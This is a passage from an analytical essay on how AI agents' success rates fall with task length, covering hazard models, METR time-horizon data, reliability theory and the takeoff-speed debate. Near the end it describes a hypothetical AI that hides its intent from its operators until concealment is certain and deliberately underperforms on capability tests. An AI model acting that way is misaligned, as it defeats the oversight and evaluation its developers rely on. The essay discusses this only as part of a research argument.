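where s is a time scale and k is the shape. The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

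Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every AI model, clustered around 0.6, and a shape of about 0.37 for people. The shape hardly changed as models improved, so almost all the progress was in the time scale. Taken at face value, these shapes mean that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute, and the effect is stronger in people. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would then do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

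With a shape of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon (0.32^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.15). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 would correspond to a shape of about 0.8. The next table compares four curves for an agent (or person) with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 7.4 hours |
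| Weibull, shape 0.37 | 0.04 seconds | 3 minutes | 26 hours |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 36 seconds | 15 minutes | 9 hours |

The curves differ most at high reliability, which much useful work requires. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the fitted Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but the difference is too small to decide between them. The human curve implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks that take them 0.04 seconds, which is implausible, so at least that curve is a poor guide that far from the data.

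METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the estimate. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

### The same curve from a mixture of tasks

The hazard may not fall within any individual task. METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and doesn't record whether an agent is still on track one hour into a 16-hour task. Tasks of the same length can also vary widely in difficulty.

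Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half the tasks of each length (the hard ones) and 16 hours on the other half (the easy ones). On four-hour tasks, it completes 6% of the hard ones and 84% of the easy ones, or 45% overall. On 16-hour tasks, it completes almost none of the hard ones and half of the easy ones, or 25% overall. A constant hazard fitted to the four-hour average would predict only 4% at 16 hours. A Weibull curve through the two averages has a shape parameter of 0.40, which implies a falling hazard, even though the hazard is constant on every task.

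Ord's 2025 essay already raised this possibility for the human data. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the success rate of a group with different abilities would fall more slowly than exponentially. This may also explain part of the gap between the human shape of 0.37 and the AI shape of 0.6, because the human curve averages over both people and tasks, while each AI curve describes a single system.

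In METR's data, an agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it had had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, six runs of the same task would have had the same outcome only 3% of the time.

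Errors in the human times can also flatten the curve. If METR lists a one-hour task as a four-hour one, an easy task is counted among the long ones and raises their success rate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically had about four human attempts, and METR had no valid timings for 29% of tasks, so it used an expert's figure instead.

### What repeated runs add

In the paper that also contains the arithmetic-chain experiments, Zhao works out how much one can learn from such curves. Zhao gives each task a hidden difficulty Z, which survival analysts call its frailty. An agent completes a task of human length t with probability

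p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

Here k is the shape for tasks of a fixed difficulty, and Z varies between tasks but has the same distribution at every length. Averaging over easy and hard tasks can only flatten the curve. A fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with any k from 0.6 upward, which includes falling, constant and rising hazards. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted shape was 0.53.

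The log-logistic curve has the same limitation, since k can be anything from β upward. Within this model, the hazard must rise if β is above 1. β is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is right at this boundary.

Running each task twice provides the missing information. If two runs of a task are independent, both succeed with probability p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k). Multiplying the exponent by 2 has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k). Because this is true for every value of Z, it is also true of the average over tasks:

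P(two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the second hour of the two-hour task is riskier than the first, so the two-hour task is harder than two one-hour runs. At k = 2, for example, the two runs are only as hard as one 1.4-hour task. If the hazard falls, as it does at k = 0.6, the two runs are as hard as one 3.2-hour task.

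The method gives the correct value of k, which is 1, for the mixture of 1-hour and 16-hour half-lives. Two runs of a four-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, and a single run of an eight-hour task also succeeds 36% of the time, so doubling the number of runs has the same effect as doubling the task length. If all the four-hour tasks had been equally hard, with a 45% success rate, both runs would have succeeded only 20% of the time.

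Zhao shows that one can test the direction of the hazard without assuming a Weibull shape within tasks. The test still requires runs to be independent given the task, and the mix of difficulties to be the same for short and long tasks.

### Whether a long task starts like a short one

We can read k as describing what happens during a task only if we also make what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the opening stretch of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. For example, the first hour of an eight-hour task must be as hard as a one-hour task.

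Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of two-hour tasks. It may get through the first hour of a two-hour task 90% of the time and the second hour 67% of the time, perhaps because its errors compound. Or two-hour tasks may be harder throughout, and it gets through each hour 77% of the time. Both explanations fit the 60% success rate, but one could tell them apart by checking how many runs of the two-hour task are still on track after the first hour's work. That would be 90% in the first case and 77% in the second.

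Zhao proves that this problem is general. If lengthening any task would lower an agent's success rate on it, a single survival curve can always fit the results. The results are then perfectly consistent with the prefix assumption, that every short task is the opening of a longer one, whatever really happens early in long tasks. More tasks, more runs or a better statistical method wouldn't help. End-of-task results can contradict the prefix assumption only in special cases, such as when an agent does better on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

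The assumption was false in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, where the same opening steps went wrong more often in longer chains. Whether it holds for software tasks is unknown. A benchmark could test this by including tasks of different lengths with the same opening, ideally the same task at two lengths, and recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

### What the reanalysis of METR's data found

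Zhao applied the two-run method to METR's two public data releases, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. For frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the median estimate of 1/k was 0.39 in the older release and 0.52 in the newer one, or k of about 2.6 and 1.9. Under the prefix assumption, the hazard would be rising steeply, the opposite of what Hamilton's fits suggested.

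The table shows how many frontier models had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1. The totals vary because some models had too few usable runs or tasks for some of the estimates.

| Runs or tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches only | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tasks of at most four hours only | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
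| Tasks with measured human times only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Runs started in the same batch may fail together for a shared reason, such as a server problem, which makes k look too high. Using pairs of runs from different batches removes this effect but leaves fewer models to study.

The last row most weakens the case for a rising hazard. When Zhao left out tasks whose human times were only estimates, none of the ten frontier models in the newer release had an interval entirely above 1. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or a change in the mix of tasks could explain this, but could not identify the cause.

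The evidence for a falling hazard is weaker still. Across 626 combinations of model and method in the main all-pairs analysis, no interval for k was entirely below 1. These combinations share much of their data, so they amount to far fewer than 626 independent tests. Failing to detect a falling hazard also doesn't rule one out.

Other analyses agree with Zhao's main estimates. Zhao cites a study of the same data that found that the horizon at which four runs all succeed is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. An anonymous paper that used repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks also found shapes above 1.

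A k above 1 could mean that agents become more likely to fail as they go on, or that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents from the start, so it doesn't show that errors compound. An agent could repair most of its errors and still have a k above 1 if longer tasks contain harder steps. The fitted values of k below 1 don't show that agents recover well either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces such values without any recovery.

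The value of k indicates how steeply success rises with an agent's horizon, even if the prefix assumption is false. If progress multiplies the horizon and leaves the relative difficulty of tasks unchanged, the newer release's median k of 1.9 implies that success on a single task rises from 10% to 90% as the horizon grows about fivefold. The same rise in average success over METR's tasks of a given length requires the horizon to grow at least 81-fold if β is 1 or less, as it is for nine of the ten frontier models. The variety of tasks in the benchmark may therefore make the rise in average success much more gradual, though this calculation depends on the same uncertain estimate of k.

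### Human minutes and difficulty for AI

Constant-hazard and Weibull curves both use the time a task takes a human to measure how much can go wrong. That measure works poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found tasks about equally hard for AI systems. An agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of 10 minutes would complete 87% of 2-minute tasks but 13% of 30-minute tasks. The actual success rates of models with short horizons are nearly flat over much of this range, then fall more steeply on longer tasks.

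This also means that raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability can move an agent's horizon past most of the tasks in the flat stretch at once, even though the agent's success rate at any given task length rises only a little.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and AI difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems. Their two models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

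They also plotted the systems' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, this plot looked almost identical to METR's original. METR's trend may therefore be a better measure of general ability on software tasks than of the length of task an agent can complete. The growth in METR's plot is exponential under either interpretation.

The time people need for a task can be an even worse guide to AI success outside software. In METR's follow-up work on video understanding, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, the two had little correlation. The relation METR found on shorter software tasks also may not hold for much longer ones, which could include another flat stretch or an unusually steep one.

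### An exponential decline without many steps

Success also falls roughly exponentially on a very different set of tasks, the mathematical puzzles on the website Project Euler, most of which require a program to compute a single number. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analyzed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 of these problems. They estimated the human time for each problem as the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded solution times.

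For each of 22 model configurations, they sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted a constant-hazard curve to the groups' success rates. The median R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.92. The curve for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had an R² of 0.994 and a half-life of about four hours, but R² was only 0.65 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for GPT-5.1.

Six points give limited evidence about the shape of a curve. Holmes and Schmitt fitted the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so they had to drop any group in which a model solved nothing. The fit therefore leaves out some of the hardest problems. GPT-5.4's estimated half-life ranged from 3.8 to 5.0 hours depending on the number of groups. A log-logistic curve fitted to the same model's results gave a 50% horizon of 4.3 hours, close to the constant-hazard estimate.

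A Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical idea, after which little work is left to go wrong. Holmes and Schmitt therefore consider the exponential fit encouraging but not decisive evidence for a constant rate of error. If success can fall exponentially on problems like these, the same curve on METR's tasks doesn't establish that agents fail there because of many separate steps. Tasks with known parts give better evidence for the product model. One example is MATH², a benchmark cited by Holmes and Schmitt, whose problems combine several mathematical skills. Success on them was close to the product of the success rates for the separate skills.

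The Project Euler data also suggest that retries can lengthen horizons. Some configurations put a model inside a program that let it break a problem into parts, use tools or try again. In one such program, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 1.44 hours, versus 0.56 without it, and Grok 4 Fast's was 1.73 hours, versus 0.32. The comparisons were not controlled, because the number of attempts and other details also differed.

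### The limits of METR's tasks

The shape of a success curve is easiest to determine when an agent succeeds on nearly all the short tasks and fails on nearly all the long ones. The strongest models now complete too many of METR's tasks to meet this condition. In May 2026, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

The problem was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few very long tasks and more often had to guess how long people would need for them. Statistical choices also matter more when so few tasks can separate the best models. A METR research note (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

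The trend over time is less sensitive to these problems than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

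METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. This could change the doubling time. It would also distort the shape of the success curve, because the recorded times for the hardest tasks would be shorter than if the people who timed the easy tasks had done them.

METR's tasks are also neater than most work. They have clear instructions and a program that scores the result, and an agent can complete them without knowing a company's history or dealing with other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of using automatic scoring. A curve fitted to the neat tasks may have the wrong shape for messier ones, especially if agents notice their errors mainly when a test fails.

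*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results that METR released in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgment. One new task was to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful.

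## How much steepness survives

The table compares the main ways a ten-step task can depart from the product model. In every row, all subskills have the same success rate p.

| Structure | p at 10% success | p at 90% success | 10-90 width in p | 10-90 width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product model | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.195 | 3.20 |
| Correlation of 1/2 between performances | 0.517 | 0.984 | 0.47 | 4.0 |
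| Full correlation | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 4.39 |
| Three tries per step, every failure noticed | 0.410 | 0.781 | 0.37 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited tries, checker catches 90% of errors | 0.279 | 0.904 | 0.63 | 3.20 |
| Voting on each step with a lead of three | 0.611 | 0.820 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Ten separate routes of ten subskills each | 0.634 | 0.854 | 0.22 | 1.22 |

In the last row, one route fails with probability 1 − p^10, so all ten fail with probability (1 − p^10)^10. The task succeeds 10% of the time when 1 − p^10 = 0.9^(1/10) = 0.9895, which gives p = 0.634. It succeeds 90% of the time when 1 − p^10 = 0.1^(1/10) = 0.794, which gives p = 0.854. The log-odds of these two values of p are 0.549 and 1.764.

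On a scale of p, every structure's curve is less steep than the product model's, though only slightly so for voting and separate routes. On a log-odds scale, only correlation makes the rise more gradual. The checker moves the curve without changing its width, while independent retries, votes and routes move it earlier and make it two to three times as steep.

So retries and alternative routes do not guarantee that AI progress on a task will be gradual. With three tries per step, p has to rise by 37 points instead of the product model's 20, but those 37 points lie in the middle of its S-curve, where skills improve fastest. The product model's 20 points lie near the top, where each point takes much longer.

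### Which axis fits progress over time

Log-odds are the right axis if skills improve logistically with time. The next table covers other growth patterns. Each entry is the time the task takes to rise from 10% to 90% success, as a percentage of the time a single skill takes.

| Structure | p gains equal points each year | p grows logistically | −ln p shrinks by a constant factor | 1 − p shrinks by a constant factor |
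|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product model | 24% | 73% | 100% | 135% |
| Three tries per step | 46% | 37% | 42% | 45% |
| Checker catching 90% of errors | 78% | 73% | 82% | 92% |
| Voting with a lead of three | 26% | 24% | 29% | 35% |
| Ten separate routes | 27% | 28% | 34% | 42% |

Under Schaeffer and colleagues' scaling law, where −ln p shrinks by a constant factor, success on a ten-part task rises no faster than success on a single skill. If the failure rate shrinks by a constant factor instead, success on the ten-part task rises more slowly than on a single skill. The extra steepness of the product model therefore depends heavily on how skills improve.

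The effect of retries, votes and routes is more robust, since they make the rise faster than under the product model in every column except the first. The first column is probably the least realistic, because a skill can't gain equal points forever and logistic curves fit Epoch AI's benchmark data fairly well. But those data cover whole benchmarks, and a single skill may follow a different curve.

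None of the columns covers a subskill that improves abruptly. If all ten subskills go from 10% to 99% between one model and the next, success on the task goes from practically zero to about 90%, and that change is abrupt on any choice of axis.

### Counting decisive subskills

Why does the choice of axis matter so much? Call a subskill decisive in a particular attempt if, given how everything else went, the task succeeds when that subskill succeeds and fails when it fails. If the subskills are independent and all have success rate p, and h(p) is the task's success rate, then

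h'(p) = expected number of decisive subskills

Mathematicians call this Russo's formula and use it to study percolation, the question of when random links join up into a connected path. Grimmett (2016) notes in *The work of Lucio Russo on percolation* that essentially the same equation appears in a textbook on reliability theory.

The derivation starts by giving each subskill its own success rate. Raising one subskill's rate by a small amount raises the task's success rate by that amount times the chance that the subskill is decisive. When all the rates rise together, these effects add.

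Under the product model, a subskill is decisive when the other nine succeed. The task succeeds half the time at p = 0.933, where the expected number of decisive subskills is 10 × 0.933^9, or 5.4. A single skill is always decisive, so the ten-part curve is 5.4 times as steep at its midpoint as the single-skill curve.

A small step in log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times the size of the step. For a single skill at its midpoint, this factor is 0.25, which is also the slope in log-odds. At the ten-part task's midpoint, p = 0.933, the subskills are already so good that the factor is only 0.062. An average of 5.4 of them are decisive there, so the slope is 5.4 × 0.062 = 0.33. With ten separate routes, the midpoint is at p = 0.763, where the factor is 0.18. An average of 4.7 of the hundred subskills are decisive there, so the slope is 0.85.

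There is a lower limit on steepness in log-odds. Birnbaum and Esary (1965), in *Some Inequalities for Reliability Functions*, discuss an inequality that Moore and Shannon first proved for networks of relays:

h'(p) ≥ h(1 − h) / (p(1 − p))

If the subskills are independent and equally reliable, and fixing a failed one never makes the task fail, then raising every subskill by one unit of log-odds raises the task's log-odds by at least one unit. The task's 10-90 width therefore cannot exceed 4.39, the width for a single skill, however many backups the task has.

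The proof uses only one earlier result, that nondecreasing functions of independent variables have a covariance of at least zero. Let S be the number of subskills that succeed, and let T be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) shows, while deriving Russo's formula, that h'(p) is the covariance of T and S divided by p(1 − p). Turning a failed subskill into a success raises S by 1 and T by at most 1, so S − T never falls. The covariance of T and S − T is therefore at least zero, so the covariance of T and S is at least the variance of T, which is h(1 − h).

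A width above 4.39 must therefore come from something the theorem excludes, such as correlated failures or subskills that improve at different speeds. Birnbaum and Esary warn that the parts of real systems often fail together.

They also give a sharper inequality, (−p ln p) h'(p) ≥ −h ln h, which the product model satisfies with equality. If −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each year, no arrangement of independent parts has a success rate that rises more gradually than the strict product's, so allowing second chances can only speed up the rise.

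Steepness also has an upper limit. Schützenberger, in *Processing and Transmission of Information*, discusses another inequality from Moore and Shannon, for a system of n parts:

h'(p)² ≤ n h(1 − h) / (p(1 − p))

If a system of a hundred parts succeeds half the time at p = 1/2, its curve can be at most ten times as steep there as a single part's. The limit grows with the square root of the number of parts, and a majority vote among many parts reaches about 80% of that limit.

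Schützenberger shows that n can be replaced by the average number of parts someone must inspect in sequence to know whether the whole works. Under the product model, inspection can stop at the first failure. At the midpoint of the ten-part task, this takes 7.5 inspections on average, which limits the slope in p to 5.5, close to the actual slope of 5.4.

The length of the routes also limits how steeply success can rise with p. According to *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms* (2013), if no route needs more than k subskills, at most k of them can be decisive in a successful attempt. For success to go from 10% to 90%, p must therefore rise by a factor of at least 9^(1/k). For k = 10, the minimum rise is about 25%, no matter how many routes there are.

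### Sharp switches from unreliable parts

Engineers sometimes want as steep a curve as they can get. A relay is an electrical switch that should close when it receives a signal and stay open otherwise. A bad one sometimes fails to close on a signal and sometimes closes without one. Moore and Shannon showed in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (1956) that enough relays, properly arranged, can make a circuit as reliable as one likes, however unreliable the relays are. Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues explain in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* that the method is to replace a relay with a network of identical relays.

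For example, put two relays in a row, and connect a second such pair in parallel. Current flows if both relays in either pair are closed, which has probability

1 − (1 − p²)²

This equals p at p = 0.618. The network closes more often than a single relay above that point and less often below it. *Generalized S-Shapedness of Reliability Functions* credits Moore and Shannon with the general result that a reliability curve that crosses the diagonal does so in an S shape.

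We can replace every relay in the network with a copy of the network, and repeat until there are 4^6 = 4,096 relays. If a single relay closes 70% of the time when it should and 55% of the time when it shouldn't, the finished circuit closes 99.9% of the time when it should and 3.5% when it shouldn't.

Redundancy therefore creates a threshold, so an AI system with many routes, retries and votes could go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding after all its subskills improve modestly.

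Such a jump can happen without one last missing skill to explain it. Grimmett describes a theorem by Russo showing that if each part is only rarely decisive, whatever the value of p, the chance that the whole works rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within a narrow range of p.

### Putting dependence back

These steep curves rely on independent failures. Suppose an agent gets three tries at each of ten steps, but after some first failures the retries are bound to fail too, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the step. If this happens after a tenth of first failures, the 10-90 width grows from 1.64 to 2.44 units of log-odds. If it happens after half of them, the width is 3.28, slightly more than the product model's 3.20. Retries still raise the overall success rate, but the curve is no longer steeper than with a single try.

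Repeated runs of an agent usually have the same outcome, so retries probably add little steepness in practice unless the agent changes something between tries. Voting among models that tend to make the same mistakes probably adds little too.

Dependence doesn't always flatten a curve. *Influence and sharp-threshold theorems for monotonic measures* proves a sharp-threshold theorem for certain systems whose parts tend to succeed together. The curve for retries flattens because some failures have a cause that further tries don't remove.

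Differences between tasks matter even more. Suppose task difficulty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units. Even if each task switched instantly from certain failure to certain success, the average success rate would take 2 × 1.28 × 2 = 5.1 units to rise from 10% to 90%.

Using a realistic curve for each task widens the average curve only a little. The two widths combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the average curve is about √(5.1² + 3.2²) = 6.0 units wide under the product model and 5.2 units wide with voting. A threefold difference in steepness between the single-task curves becomes a difference of about 15% between the average curves.

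Real benchmarks may vary more than this. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data on software issues, allowing five tries instead of one raised DeepSWE-preview's average success by 18.5 points. If difficulty is spread evenly, the extra tries are equivalent to 2.08 units of log-odds, so each unit added about 9 points. At that rate, average success would take about nine units to rise from 10% to 90%. The same calculation for Devstral-2 gives about 13 units.

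An average over tasks measures how much of the work an AI system can do, which differs from its chance of doing a whole job alone. If the job requires every task, AI can't complete it until it can do the hardest one. The share of tasks that AI can do may then rise slowly for years before its success at the whole job goes from 10% to 90% within three or four units of log-odds. Jobs across an economy have different hardest tasks, so the total across jobs rises gradually unless the same obstacle holds up many of them.

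### The missing-skill argument, premise by premise

The last missing skill can cause a sudden jump in AI's ability to help or harm the world only if it is essential, has no substitute, arrives quickly, and is the only thing holding up many valuable tasks.

These premises are close to the center of an older dispute about AI takeoff, the period in which AI's effects go from modest to enormous. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) expects a slow takeoff. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so a slightly worse version of very powerful AI should come first. That version, he says, would already transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military strength. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied to the essay at length in a published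 discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

**Is the skill essential?** Yudkowsky first replies that having 19 of the 20 insights behind a later system doesn't give an earlier one 95% of the later system's ability, which the product model illustrates well. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, took most of its ideas from earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Yudkowsky also asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's value.

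This refutes any general rule that a nearly complete precursor has nearly the full effect. It doesn't show that a given skill is essential, because a system that lacks one insight may get a similar result with more computation or a cruder method. The gradualist view requires only that such alternatives usually exist for valuable work, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires a case where none exists.

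**Can anything substitute for it?** In ordinary work, people can usually supply the skill a machine lacks. AI Impacts makes this point in reply to the argument that a machine must match a person in every respect before it can take over a task. For example, drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that some of a machine's strengths can't be combined with a person's skills in this way. A computer that reacts very fast but can't drive safely doesn't help a human driver.

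Yudkowsky's best example is an AI system that wants to act against its operators. If it could hide only 95% of what its actions meant, it would do nothing suspicious, because it wouldn't want to be caught. Once it was confident it could hide everything, it would act. Its behavior would therefore change suddenly even if its ability to conceal improved smoothly.

This case is stronger than the missing-skill argument in one respect, because even a wide success curve doesn't prevent the jump. An agent that acts only when it has a 99% chance of success makes no attempts when its chance is 50% or 90%. Tests that measure the ability directly could still show it growing, unless the system deliberately underperforms on them.

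Yudkowsky also gives examples of thresholds outside the AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval and production take months. That threshold could delay the benefits of AI, and many of them could then arrive together, but only if AI or a change in the rules removes the remaining obstacle quickly.

If every other subskill is nearly perfect and the agent gets a single try, the task's success rate rises about as fast as the remaining subskill does. Voting on that step can make the rise several times as fast, so even a skill that improves gradually can cause a jump. The more slowly it improves, though, the more warning there is. AI Impacts gives an economic reason to doubt that a missing skill would arrive quickly. Suppose guns that fire at 500 meters per second are a hundred times as useful as slower ones, and the best guns now reach 100 meters per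 second. Manufacturers would be willing to make the faster gun even if it were nearly a hundred times as expensive, so the speed of guns might jump without a jump in value for money.

If the argument holds for a missing skill, developers will buy a poor and expensive version as soon as it is worth having. This seems right if they know what is missing and can make progress by spending more. The argument fails if nobody has identified the skill, or if the skill depends on an idea that money doesn't reliably produce. AI Impacts itself describes the argument as theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

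The historical record supports the gradualist view. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it equals, and had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years. On that measure, some jumps in AI performance would be noticeable but not extraordinary. On the ten-step task at p = 0.8, for example, allowing three independent tries per step has the same effect as raising every subskill by 3.4 units of log-odds, which equals 3.4 years of progress if skills gain one unit a year.

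Yudkowsky answers that AI could speed up its own improvement. A system slightly better at designing AI might build a better designer, which builds a better one still, and past technologies had nothing like this ability to rewrite and test themselves. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and rarely become fast and strong enough to dominate. That is a reason to ask for evidence about this loop, but not to think it will be weak. If it is strong, a missing skill could go from useless to excellent in what looks from outside like a very short time, even if each step is smooth.

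Yudkowsky also points out that a precursor can give little warning. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. So even if Christiano is right that a slightly worse system always comes first, it matters how much earlier it comes.

The main evidence that many tasks could depend on the same missing skill is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do such things, whereas AI developers select for usefulness and should find useful intermediate systems. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to sharing knowledge through language, not to individual intelligence.

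Yudkowsky accepts that evolution was selecting for other things, but he argues that a modest number of genetic changes still gave humans competence in many areas it had never selected for, so a small change in design can produce many abilities together. Christiano's reply explains why evolution might have skipped the intermediate stages, but it doesn't show that AI development must pass through them slowly.

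The chimpanzee case makes it plausible that one ability matters for a very wide range of tasks, but it is weaker evidence that today's AI systems lack such an ability. The steady growth of METR's time horizons fits Christiano's picture better, though an average over varied tasks could look smooth even if particular abilities arrived abruptly.

Continual learning, the candidate mentioned at the start, seems to satisfy the fourth premise better than the second. Many long jobs require learning from experience, but developers can retrain a model, and an agent can keep notes and read them later. These substitutes are clumsy, so better learning could still make systems much faster and more reliable, though these would be systems that people already use.

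The two sides also disagree about what a jump would look like in economic data. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the gradualist view with British economic output, which follows a smooth curve even through the Industrial Revolution. On this view, people would have time to notice the change, test weaker systems and prepare. Yudkowsky expects output to stay near its usual trend until the world changes abruptly, because he thinks regulation and slow adoption will limit the effects of weaker AI.

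*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that smooth progress in AI can look sudden in such data. Suppose the AI-driven part of the economy starts at a thousandth of total output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output then grows by 3%, 4%, 7%, 19%, 58% and 142% in successive years. It grows by only about two thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so this wouldn't count as a slow takeoff, even though AI's part grew at a constant rate. Someone watching total output would have perhaps two years of clear warning, but could have seen the trend from the beginning by watching AI's part.
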